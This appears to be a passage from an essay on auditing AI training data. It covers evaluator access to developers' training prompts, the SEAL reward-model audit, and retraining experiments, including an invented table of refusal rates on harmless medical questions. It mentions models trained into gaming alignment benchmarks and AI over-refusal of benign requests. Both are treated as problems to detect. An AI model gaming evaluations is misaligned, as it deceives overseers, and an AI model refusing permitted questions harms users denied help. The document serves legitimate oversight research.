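These terms cover selected data. If OpenAI chose the transcripts, an assessor could study the prompts in them but couldn't work out how common each kind was. A random sample would solve most of this problem. If 5% of the prompts were of one kind, an assessor with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts could estimate that share to within about 1.4 percentage points. The sample would still leave out prompts that staff had rejected before training, so the assessor should ask for a sample of those too.

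Anthropic describes outside evaluators' access by role. It writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training" and follow the decisions behind them, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should be able to see. Сизов (2026), relaying Anthropic's terms in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The researchers can presumably see training prompts if those teams can, though not necessarily all of them.

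Evaluators also can't tell from the prompts alone why someone chose them. To learn why Anthropic left out the impossible-task environments, for example, they would need to talk to staff or read internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critic Sydney Von Arx points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

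Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they find. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo emphasises its right to explain such limits publicly.

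METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a developer can withhold important evidence even when it can't veto a report. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Although that assessment was about the speed of AI research, a report on training prompts could face similar redactions because Anthropic treats training information as commercially sensitive.

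*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Access to prompts would help, because an evaluator with both the training and test prompts could look for close matches, such as the honeypots used to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes organising assessments around claims that evaluators can verify or disprove, and "No training prompt was based on this test" would be a suitable claim.

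Prompt sets change with each model, so a single inspection soon goes out of date. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### What SEAL can audit

An evaluator with access to a large dataset needs a way to summarise the values models learn from it. SEAL is a method for doing this with datasets of comparisons between answers. Revel and colleagues applied it to 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset and to a small open reward model trained partly on those pairs.

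GPT-4 Turbo first labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two were intended values, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were features such as eloquence and positive tone that a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the reward:

reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₁₉f₁₉ + error

Each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is the number of points the feature adds to the reward. Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's data and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards. Eloquence still raised the reward after training, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40.

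The audit also found that training raised the reward model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74% of pairs. The model still gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected in the other 26%, including 8% of all pairs where it had agreed with people before this training.

Some of the human labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's choices matched the human labels on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as people both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it ranked the opposite way both times. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs. A curator could have people reread the pairs where both models' choices differ from the label. But two models can share a bias, and Revel and colleagues found that some feature labels changed when they used a different model, so the audit can't settle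 whether the models or the human labels are right.

SEAL provides very little information about the choice of prompts. Its α term has a separate value for each prompt and absorbs anything that affects both answers equally. If a question about poisons lowers both scores by three points, α falls by three and the feature estimates don't change. A dataset with no questions about poisons could therefore get the same results as one with thousands. A full audit would combine SEAL with a coverage map and report, for each kind of prompt, how often the preferred answer helps, refuses or takes a side.

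### Changing one part and retraining

Reading a dataset shows what people chose, but it doesn't show how much their choice mattered. To find that out, someone has to change it and train again. Published experiments have already swapped rewards or answers in this way, and a curator can do the same on a small model:

1. Choose a behaviour and the block of prompts that should have taught it. Prepare one test from new prompts of the same kind and another from real conversations, and keep both out of training.
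2. Train the small model with the complete pipeline three times, using different random seeds. The differences between these runs show how much results vary by chance. Train every later version three times too.
3. Remove the block and retrain, adding ordinary prompts so that the amount of training stays the same. For comparison, do the same with a random block of equal size.
4. Put the block back and replace the judge model, keeping the specification the same.
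5. Restore the original judge and change the starting model. If the starting model was also the judge, keep the old one as judge, because otherwise two things change at once.

If a preference model gives the grades, the team should test another version with the block also removed from that model's training data.

In this invented example, a team wants to know why its model rarely refuses harmless medical questions. The table shows the average refusal rate on each test, and repeated runs differ by about two percentage points.

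| Version | New prompts like the medical block | Real medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pipeline | 12% | 10% |
| Random block removed | 12% | 11% |
| Medical block removed | 25% | 13% |
| Different judge | 5% | 4% |
| Different starting model | 14% | 11% |

The medical block prevented many refusals on prompts like its own, but few in real conversations. Changing the judge made a clear difference in both. The person who picked the judge therefore had more influence on what users experienced than the person who picked this block. A team that tested only prompts like the block's own would have concluded the opposite.

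The change of starting model made no clear difference, but the two models may have had similar tendencies. The size of the effect depends on the replacement, and swapping in an absurd judge would make the choice of judge look all-important. Replacements should therefore be options the team could realistically have used, such as its second choice of judge.

If removing a block of prompts changes nothing, other prompts may teach the same behaviour, or the starting model may already have had it. The block may also have had no effect because all the sampled answers to each prompt got the same grade. Training logs can show whether this happened, and testing the starting model can show whether it already had the behaviour.

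The effects may also depend on each other. For example, the block may matter only because the original judge rewards good medical answers. To check, the team can remove the block and use the new judge in the same run. If removing the block raises refusals by 13 points with the original judge but only two with the new one, the people who chose the prompts and the judge shared control of the result. The team can similarly test the influence of whoever wrote the specification by changing one principle and having the original judge regrade the answers.

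The five versions in the table require 15 training runs. These would cost about $35,000 if each cost about $2,300, the estimate for Paulus and colleagues' longest run. Three more runs for the combined change would add about $7,000. Testing 15 models on 2,000 prompts each produces 30,000 answers, which a judge model could grade for under $300 at Lambert's prices. Having people check 100 answers per model would cost $1,500 to $15,000, at $1 to $10 per check. Staff time would be extra.

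Outsiders can run this inspection on a fully open release, using public chat logs in place of private traffic. For Claude or GPT models, they would need the company's prompts, judge and starting model, and permission to train with them, not just to read the training data.

Results from a small model may not hold for a large one. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiments, the best mix of training languages differed between the smaller and larger models. A developer can check the most important result on its main model by resuming training from a late checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it tested extra alignment environments for Mythos 5. This takes less compute than a full run, but it can't undo what the model learned from the block before that checkpoint.
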